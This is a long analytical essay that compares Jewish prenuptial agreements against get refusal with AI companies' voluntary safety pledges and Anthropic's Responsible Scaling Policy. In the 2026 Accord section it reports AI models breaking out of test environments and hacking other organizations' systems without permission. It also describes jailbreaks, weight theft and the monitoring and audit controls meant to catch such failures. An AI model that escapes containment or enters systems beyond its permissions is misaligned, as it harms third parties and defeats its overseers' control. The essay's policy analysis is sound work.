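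Civil courts can offer more help than Jewish law can accept. *Court Enforces Arbitration Award Requiring Husband to Furnish Jewish Bill of Divorce* reports on *S.I. v. M.I.*, a New Jersey case from March 2024. A rabbi acting as arbitrator had ordered a husband to give a get, and the trial judge declined to confirm the award because doing so would mean ordering a religious act. The appeal court reversed that decision under neutral principles. New Jersey judges had reasoned similarly in *Ava Satz vs Allen Satz*, where a husband promised in his divorce settlement to obey a beth din's ruling. But Broyde warns that a get is invalid if a state court orders the husband to give it under threat of punishment for contempt. A judgment for unpaid support largely avoids this danger.

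### What happened in Ontario

All these American rulings depend on the state enforcing arbitration agreements between spouses. Ontario restricted such enforcement in 2006, after a public dispute over plans for family arbitration under Islamic law. Under the new rules, a family arbitration has legal effect only if the arbitrator applies Canadian law and the spouses agreed to arbitrate after their dispute arose. A prenuptial agreement to have a beth din rule by Jewish law meets neither condition.

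According to Broyde, the change invalidated every prenuptial agreement in the province that relied on an arbitration clause, including those that had been valid when the couples signed them. Husbands no longer had to find a loophole or persuade their wives to release them, and the contract's amendment lock could not stop the legislature from changing the law.

Canadian wives still had other remedies. Weiss lists a 1990 federal law that lets a divorce court dismiss the applications of a spouse who maintains religious barriers to remarriage. A 1986 Ontario law lets a court set aside a separation agreement if one spouse traded concessions for a get. In 2007, a Canadian court also awarded damages to a woman whose former husband had promised her a get in their divorce agreement and then broken that promise.

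Broyde considers a similar change in American state law a much more serious threat to the agreement than the rabbinical objections he spends most of his article answering. Some people want to restrict religious arbitration because they think it harms women, and others because they want to keep Islamic law out of the courts. Broyde recommends revising the form regularly, and the Beth Din of America already has special versions for California and Canada. A new form protects future couples, but if a couple signed the old one, both spouses would have to sign again, and a husband already thinking about divorce may not want to.

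### Does the agreement work?

Radzyner reports that members of the Beth Din of America have claimed a 100 percent success rate for the prenuptial agreement. They said it led to a quick settlement in most cases, and that the few husbands who at first refused to give the get later gave it. The organization's director, Rabbi Shlomo Weissmann, told The Forward that wives had invoked the agreement dozens of times and that it consistently produced a get early in the process, but he would not discuss individual cases.

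These claims are hard to assess without knowing what counts as a success. In *Esther L.*, which came after the claim of 100 percent, the husband had still not given the get nine months after the panel told him to. If he gave it later, a count of eventual gets would include his case. It would also include the case of a wife who got her divorce by forgiving the debt and giving up her share of the house.

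The number of couples who have signed is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how often husbands who signed later refuse a get, or compare them with husbands who did not sign. Even that comparison could mislead, because a man who readily signs may be one who would never withhold a get. Susan Aranoff, a director of the advocacy group Agunah International, made this argument to The Forward about the grooms who signed in the 1990s. She thought they were more progressive than most, and that disputes were starting to reach the courts because more ordinary grooms were now signing.

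The effect of such selection can be large. Suppose 1,000 couples divorce and half the husbands had signed the agreement. Suppose also that 2% of the signers would refuse a get without the agreement, compared with 10% of the non-signers. If the agreement had no effect, 10 signers and 50 non-signers would refuse, and it would appear to have prevented four out of five refusals among signers.

There is also a bias in the other direction. A husband may give the get at once because he remembers what he signed, and then, as Radzyner points out, no court learns that the agreement helped. The cases that reach a beth din are probably the hardest, so counting failures among them would make the agreement look worse than it is.

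A more informative study would compare couples married by the same rabbis shortly before and after those rabbis began to require the agreement. It would measure how long each get took and what the wife conceded for it. Without such data, the best evidence is probably indirect. *Esther L.* shows that a wife can obtain an enforceable judgment for the full sum, which gives a husband with assets a good reason not to delay the get. Weiss, who has criticized the agreement since 1999, grants that prenuptial agreements of this kind have arguably discouraged husbands from withholding gets.

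### Pressure from the community

A groom who expects to be difficult in a divorce has no reason to sign unless someone insists, and the rabbi is best placed to do so. The Rabbinical Council of America told its members to make sure that every couple they married had such an agreement. Three years later, in an informal survey in November 2009, about a third of the members who responded said they would not perform a wedding without one, and slightly more than a third encouraged it but did not require it. Fishbayn Joffe (2016), in *Date Night at the Halachic Post Nup Party*, wrote that many rabbis were still not complying.

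Some congregants have in turn pressured the rabbis. Rabbi Jeremy Stern, then director of the Organization for the Resolution of Agunot, an American advocacy group, resigned from his synagogue because its rabbi did not support the agreement. He urged others to ask about the agreement when hiring clergy. The Jewish Orthodox Feminist Alliance started a list where people could report the practice in their own communities, so that couples could use it to choose where to worship and marry.

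The community can also act after a separation. The award in *Esther L.* subjected the husband to *harchakot de-Rabbeinu Tam* if he missed a deadline for the get. These are traditional measures by which a community keeps its distance from a man who defies a beth din. The civil court took no position on that part of the award. Shunning works on a man who cares about his neighbours' opinion, even if he can easily afford $200 a day. It has no effect on a man who has left the community, but he may still have a salary or house that a court can reach.

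### The wives it does not help

The agreement is of no use to a woman whose husband is missing or in a coma, since he cannot give a get however much he owes. It is also weak against a husband with nothing to seize. Radzyner notes that the payment comes to $4,500 a month, while the average American monthly wage in 2015 was $4,008. A man on that wage would fall further behind every month, and once he knows he can never pay, a larger debt may not worry him. If the couple has property, the beth din can sometimes collect from his share, as it did in *Esther L.*

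Rich husbands pose the opposite problem, because they can afford to wait. A case that did not involve the agreement shows how long a dispute can last despite financial pressure. According to LexBlog, a beth din ordered Yehuda Litton in December 2008 to pay his former wife $5,000 a month until he gave her a get, and $3,500 a month afterwards. Giving it would have saved him $1,500 a month, or about $49 a day. The couple's litigation lasted almost 15 years.

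Couples who married without a prenuptial agreement can still sign the postnuptial form. Fishbayn Joffe, a legal scholar who studies the agunah problem, signed one with her husband 21 years after their wedding, at a synagogue party held for the purpose. But the form needs the husband's signature, so the couple has to sign before a dispute begins. In New York, a wife without any agreement can turn to two statutes that Weiss describes. Since 1983, a spouse who sues for divorce has had to swear that they have removed all barriers to the other's remarriage before the court will grant the divorce. A 1992 law lets judges consider such barriers when they divide property or set support.

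Weiss's main complaint concerns women who did sign. An Israeli lawyer who founded the Center for Women's Justice, she wrote the 1999 article *Sign at Your Own Risk*. She fears that a pious bride will feel obliged to let the beth din divide the couple's property as well. The wife then gets arbitrators instead of a civil judge, and they are less equipped to hear witnesses, charge for their time and allow almost no appeal. Weiss argues that a beth din is also more likely to encourage a wife to trade financial rights for a get, and that the wife may fare even worse if it blames her for the end of the marriage.

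Defenders can reply that the property clause is optional. The wife in *Esther L.* had accepted arbitration of property, which helped her collect but also left her owing her husband $135,000. She asked the beth din to modify the award and lost. The decision does not show whether a civil judge would have treated her better.

Weiss also objects that the daily sum may never come due. Willig has written that he did not intend the sum to give wives extra money on top of a divorce settlement. She says a husband who reads this may expect the panel to cancel his debt whenever he finally gives the get. If he is right, delay costs him nothing. This seems to be her most serious criticism, because it would undo the agreement's effect even on a husband who can pay. In *Esther L.*, however, the panel charged the husband for all 407 days, and giving the get would have saved him only what remained in escrow.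 One award does not establish a policy, but it is a better guide for husbands than an article from 2012.

Weiss's own proposal would limit rabbis to the ceremony. A spouse who has not cooperated within 12 months of a written request would owe $2,000 a month or half their salary, whichever is greater, plus damages for emotional distress. A civil court would decide all disputes. A judge would find this clearer, but it openly ties the payments to the get, which the drafters of the American form deliberately avoided. Weiss answers that the damages for distress compensate for harm already done, and that the husband would owe them even after giving the get. However, the monthly payments would stop on the day he gave it, so a strict beth din could still regard the get as coerced.

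### The same idea in Israel

In Israel, two rabbis and the rabbinical court advocate Rachel Levmore began work in 2004 on the Agreement for Mutual Respect, which is separate from the Beth Din of America's Israeli form. The agreement uses the same mechanism, high support payments that end with the get, but differs in most of the details that Radzyner and Weiss describe.

| | Beth Din of America's standard form | Agreement for Mutual Respect |
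|---|---|---|
| Payment | $150 a day, or 112% of the average US wage in 2015 | 6,000 shekels a month (63% of the average Israeli wage in 2015) or half the payer's net wage |
| Who can owe it | The husband | Either spouse |
| When it starts | After separation and written notice | Six to nine months after notice, even if the couple still live together |
| Can a judge reduce it? | Yes | No, under its terms |
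| Who decides | A beth din that supports the agreement | An Israeli civil or rabbinical court, depending on who files first |

The Israeli contract's terms are in some ways better for a wife. Half of a rich man's income may be enough to persuade him to divorce her, and he cannot hope that a sympathetic panel will waive it. Yet Radzyner thinks the contract is much less likely to get her a divorce, for the reason given in the last row of the table. A husband who files for divorce in a rabbinical court can attach the question of support to his case. Weiss expects that court to void the payment as improper pressure. She adds that it may enforce a wife's debt more readily than a husband's, because the rule against coerced gets protects only the husband.

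Israeli rabbinical judges can also defeat the contract. Some say they will not arrange a get while such a payment is in force, and the wife cannot go elsewhere for one. A husband who knows this has little reason to fear the debt, since his wife must cancel it before she can receive the get.

Radzyner describes a couple in Israel who signed an agreement in 1997 with the same wording as the Hebrew text of the American form. When the wife tried to use it, the head of the Tel Aviv rabbinical court, Rabbi Chaim Shlomo Shaanan, wrote a draft ruling with five pages of reasons why the husband's promise was invalid. The case is close to an experiment, because American courts and rabbis had accepted the same text. A judge willing to apply the contract seems to matter more than the size of the payment, the waiting period or whether both spouses owe the payment. American couples, unlike Israeli couples,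 can choose that judge when they sign.

The judges' attitude toward prenuptial agreements may change. In the late 1970s, some Israeli rabbinical judges held that if a wife won high support payments in civil court, any resulting get might be coerced, and they refused to arrange the divorce until she dropped her claim. Such claims were unusual then. In 1963 the rabbinical courts had handled more than eight times as many support cases as the civil courts, but by 1993 the civil courts handled more, and they now handle over twice as many. This objection has almost disappeared from the rabbinical courts' rulings. Radzyner suspects that the judges gave way because they could not refuse to divorce most couples. He thinks they might give way on prenuptial agreements too if enough couples sign them, though he does not predict it.

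## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies have twice given the White House a safety pledge, first under President Biden in 2023 and again under President Trump in September 2026. Both pledges were public and signed, but the companies did not agree to pay anything if they broke them. The pledges are therefore a fair test of what a signature achieves without a debt like the husband's $150 a day in the prenuptial agreement.

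### The eight promises of 2023

Seven companies signed up in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, runs to three pages. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which staff and outsiders try to make a model do harm;
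2. share information about dangers with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and dishonest employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on each major new model's abilities, limits and safety tests;
7. prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
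8. develop AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are specific enough to check, such as the one to pay people who report flaws. But in the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams," and nobody could say when a company had broken that promise.

The promises to red-team and report are also limited to models that are more powerful overall than the company's best existing model. A company could therefore release a slightly weaker model that is better at biology without having to red-team it or report on it. The July version was looser still for companies behind the leaders, because it covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Such a company might have released several new models before one qualified.

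The companies wrote that they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. They evidently expected the law to take over at some point, though stating an intention to continue until then did not amount to a promise.

### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the promises with what the companies had published by the end of 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied each one to all 16 signatories, for 480 judgments. The promise to reward outsiders, for instance, became two indicators: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty program covered AI systems.

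Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. If two careful readers on the same project differed on a quarter of the scores, a judge would presumably struggle too.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

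Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92.2%. This average is inflated because half of them made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks, but the other eight still averaged about 84%. All 16 companies also published their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues observe that the market already rewards companies for doing so.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where all 16 together earned 8 of a possible 48 points (17%) and eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a program for detecting insider threats. The companies scored 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

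The scores measure what outsiders can verify better than they measure what companies did, because a company scored zero whenever the researchers found no public evidence. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well and sensibly decline to describe how, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The pattern of scores is consistent with companies keeping the promises that help them sell products and neglecting the rest, but the study cannot establish that they did so.

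The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that undermined it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior, because the companies that sign readily, like the bridegrooms who do, may be those that would have behaved well anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. They recommend that companies publicly report what they did about each commitment six months after making a pledge, partly so that readers can tell whether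 anything changed.

Pledges can also avoid vague wording by asking for something that outsiders can see. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which asked them to publish safety frameworks. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford reported from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that Google DeepMind had updated its framework and that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had released theirs. Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it later.

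### The 2026 Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind.) Six company leaders signed it with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 pledge, did not sign.

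The companies had good reason to offer reassurance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the accord with recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that models got beyond their test environments.

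The Accord takes up a single page, plus signatures. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of controls, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
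2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This improves on 2023, when nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The board committee may matter most, because a team or auditor that reports to independent directors has a way to raise safety warnings that executives dismiss. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

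However, auditors assess only whether the controls operate "as intended," and the company decides what is intended. If their systems run as designed, a developer that scans every conversation for signs of a cyberattack and another that scans one in a thousand could both pass. Common standards would help, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to write them, which leaves the companies under audit to set the test. They could start from a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, mentioned in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

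None of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds. If the signatories followed Wang and colleagues' advice to report after six months, the public would have their reports by the end of March 2027. It would still be hard to tell what the Accord had achieved because, as Deutscher points out, the six companies already had several of the practices in place. Anthropic has also given some outside evaluators a place inside the company, which is closer access than the Accord requires.

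The layers come with no deadline, no penalty for companies that lack them, and no outside body to enforce them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. A promise that binds only morally is close to what Schelling called a vow, except that the companies made theirs to someone else rather than to themselves.

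Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. The committee could act as the judge that the text lacks if the companies accepted its findings. But they signed before Trump had said who would sit on it or what it could do, so their signatures don't commit them to obey it.

The signatories and the president's advisers disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called the Accord only a start and told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called it a first step, one that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

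### Which parts are missing

Set against the six parts of a binding promise, the two pledges look like this:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | The White House | The president, who also signed |
| Trigger | For testing and reporting, the release of a model stronger than the company's best | Training and deploying a frontier model |
| Judge | None | An outside auditor, who reports to the company's own board |
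| Remedy | None | The company fixes the problem but owes nothing for having caused it |
| Power to collect | None | None |
| Amendment lock | None, only an intention to continue until regulation arrives | None |

The entries for the other party are probably the most doubtful. A wife waiting for a get has a strong and lasting interest in the daily payment, whereas a president's interest in a safety pledge depends on politics, and the person holding the office changes. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it said that the Biden administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities," but that administration left office about 18 months later. The commitments remained in place because nobody withdrew them, but the officials who had obtained them were gone.

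Trump has reasons both for and against holding the companies to their word. He wants rapid development, and some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife together gave it $25 million. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports these donations and cites a poll from that September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Voters may therefore push a president to act even if donors would rather he didn't. But the promise to the White House gives those voters no claim of their own, and a president who chose to press a company would have nothing to collect under any of the four layers.

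The auditor is the closest thing to a judge in either pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a three-part test of accountability: somebody must be able to observe the conduct, require an explanation for it, and impose consequences. Under the Accord, the auditor observes and the directors can demand explanations. Directors can also dismiss an executive, so individuals may face consequences, but the company as a whole faces none. Its directors also answer to shareholders, who may gain if the company releases a model before its rivals do.

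The agreed sum r is zero in the condition for when breach is unprofitable, so a company that cared only about money would break the promise for any gain. A regulator might treat a false public promise as deception, but neither pledge provides for this. The remaining deterrent is reputation, which suffers only if people can see the breach. For 11 of the 16 companies, the published evidence did not show whether they were protecting their model weights at all, and under the Accord an auditor's worst findings could go no further than the company's board.

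### Do voluntary pledges lead to law?

Defenders of voluntary pledges can accept all this and still argue that a pledge is a step toward something stronger. Wildeford argues that regulators writing rules for a new technology have to guess which ones will work, and that bad guesses do harm. His example is American environmental review, which can take more than four years and has delayed clean energy projects. If companies first try a practice voluntarily, legislators can see whether it is workable before they require it. He argues that aviation developed this way. Airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later formed the basis of federal rules.

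Federal AI policy in the United States moved from voluntary commitments to mandatory requirements and then back to voluntary measures. Biden followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that imposed mandatory requirements on developers, but Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he created a new, voluntary government review of frontier models before their release. The Accord followed nearly four months later. Its signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps," which does not commit anyone to codifying them.

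The argument is stronger outside the White House, because some later laws require developers to publish safety frameworks of the kind they first wrote voluntarily. This is decent evidence that a pledge can supply the content of a law, but much weaker evidence that the pledge caused the law, since legislators worried about AI might have acted anyway. A pledge can also make a law seem less urgent. Basu describes the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the recent safety failures, and a company that opposes new rules can now point to the document its chief executive signed. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better.

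Wildeford also thinks pledges put pressure on companies in the meantime, because a company that goes back on a public promise risks public anger and government action. But in early 2025 Google, his main example of backsliding, removed its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. It had made that commitment in 2018, after its employees protested against a military project. The pledge made the reversal visible and gave critics something to quote. Still, Wildeford concedes that companies can drop such promises whenever they like and face few immediate repercussions, or none if nobody is paying attention.

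His argument from negligence law is more promising because it could eventually cost a company money. When a court decides whether a company was careless, it often looks at what similar companies do. A safety practice that experts endorse and much of the industry follows can become the standard even for companies that never signed a pledge. A pledge might therefore help people who were not party to it, such as accident victims.

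The negligence argument is weakest for the promises that companies seem to have kept least. Suppose that thieves steal a developer's model weights and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and its lawyers point out that 16 companies have promised the White House to protect their weights. The developer's lawyers could reply that most of those companies never showed that they had done so, and cite the 17% score. Courts usually look at common practice, and a promise is poor evidence of common practice if few companies visibly keep it. The hospital would have a stronger case if the developer had failed to do something that all 16 companies did, such as publishing what its model was capable of.

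This kind of lawsuit also can't be brought until somebody has been hurt. Wildeford acknowledges this problem by describing a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, that collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. The disaster led to the state's first dam safety law, but he writes that if the dam had killed everyone on Earth, nobody would have been left to pass one.

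## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Neither White House pledge specifies what a company must do if one of its models turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did. From September 2023 to February 2026, the company promised to pause work on its models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It then withdrew the promise, and nobody could challenge the withdrawal in court, because Anthropic had written the policy itself and owed no particular party a duty to keep it.

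### If-then commitments

The original policy was largely a set of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay its work if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. He explained if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

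His main example is a model that could talk a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to build one, and a model that could act as an expert adviser would enable many more people to do it. The developer therefore promises to release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and to keep the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because users keep finding jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules) and anyone who has the weights can undo the training. A developer that can't keep both promises should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as tests showed a model getting close to this ability.

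Karnofsky presented this as a compromise between people who expect such a model soon and people who doubt it will ever exist. The doubters can agree because they expect to have to do little more than run tests. That makes it easier to get the promise, but perhaps also makes the promise easier to abandon. The rabbis worried similarly about grooms who never expect to separate.

The trigger is also much harder to observe than a separation. The ideal experiment would give talented novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model, but nobody can run it. Karnofsky suggested substitutes, such as setting novices equally difficult laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen. Most testers instead asked the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is far easier than advising a weapon-builder. A model that does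 badly on the questions is probably safe, provided the testers got its best performance out of it, but one that does well may not be dangerous. As models improve, these simpler tests no longer show whether a model is safe, and somebody has to make a judgment.

### The policy before 2026

Anthropic organized its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first concern. For these models, Anthropic promised strong measures against misuse and enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and even states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to pause training and release as needed to meet these commitments.

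Anthropic itself decided when a model had reached a level, and its board could amend the policy. Anthropic had also always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

Anthropic released the first major revision, Version 2.0, in October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy and admitting to several small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The policy also required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a sixfold scale-up made a model dangerous. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that margin. The company judged that these failures had posed at most a minimal risk. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and dropped the numerical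 margin.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains these and later changes. Testing every three months had led teams to rush, and nobody could yet measure the margin with confidence. Version 2.0 also demoted one of the original triggers, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Reaching it would now lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 was also stricter in one way, because Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far from a threshold instead of running a fixed list of tests.

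Version 2.1, in March 2025, withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, on May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that people trying to build weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

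Anthropic may well have been right about insiders, but it relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. If the standard had been a term in a contract, another party would have had to agree to the change.

The central promise survived all these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks acceptable.

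### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). For each dangerous capability, a table lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in the other. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The new version drops the old promise to keep risks acceptable whatever other developers did.

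For a model that could help a novice build a known kind of weapon, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It expected these to meet its recommendation for the industry too, but did not guarantee that they would. For a model that could help experts develop new weapons, potentially far deadlier than COVID-19, it recommended that the industry meet a higher standard, under which even well-funded groups would probably fail to steal or jailbreak the model. Anthropic itself planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection. The table therefore shows both what Anthropic thinks safety requires and the lesser measures it was prepared to promise.

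A promise to delay survives only in an appendix, for what Anthropic calls highly capable models. These are models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and the promises depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
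| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and only one of the rivals has good safeguards. The first ground for delay doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because even one careless competitor rules it out. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in this situation, so a precommitment would be most useful here. The appendix doesn't cover the novice weapon-builder. Anthropic kept the safeguards in that case but no longer promised to pause if they proved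 inadequate.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two kinds of publication. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it calls "not hard commitments," and grades its own progress on them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. The company had only moderate confidence of managing this by January 1, 2027, but reported that it had done so on October 6, 2026. Publishing a goal with a date probably helped get the work done, but if Anthropic had missed the date, it would have owed only an explanation.

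Under Version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development should go ahead. If they justify a decision largely by pointing out that competitors' models are dangerous too, it must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. The same two officials propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

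Four more versions followed in less than five months. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification because it had always been free to pause, and the sentence does not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the reviewers chosen. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons so that it depends on whether a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists a weapons team would otherwise need to recruit. In July, version 3.4 narrowed guaranteed access to the full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. None of these versions restored the promise to pause, and version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026.

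Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under the current version, the threshold is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if AI systems normally improve ninefold in a year, a doubled pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools and the tools merely kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic drew it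 while being the company bound by the threshold.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The official reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

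Karnofsky's further reason, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, was that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." If Anthropic found that a model had crossed a threshold and its safeguards weren't ready, it would have to slow down at great commercial cost. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led anyone to make an unreasonable call. Still, a company that loses money by admitting a danger has a reason to overlook it, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, raises the concern that this could mislead people about the risk.

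This is a serious problem, but it comes from the choice of judge as much as from the promise. A beth din loses nothing by finding that a husband owes $150 a day. If the husband decided the question himself, he would feel enormous pressure to find that he and his wife had never really separated. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let someone with no stake in the answer decide when it applied. But that would not have answered its other argument, because an impartial judge might have ordered it to pause while its competitors kept going.

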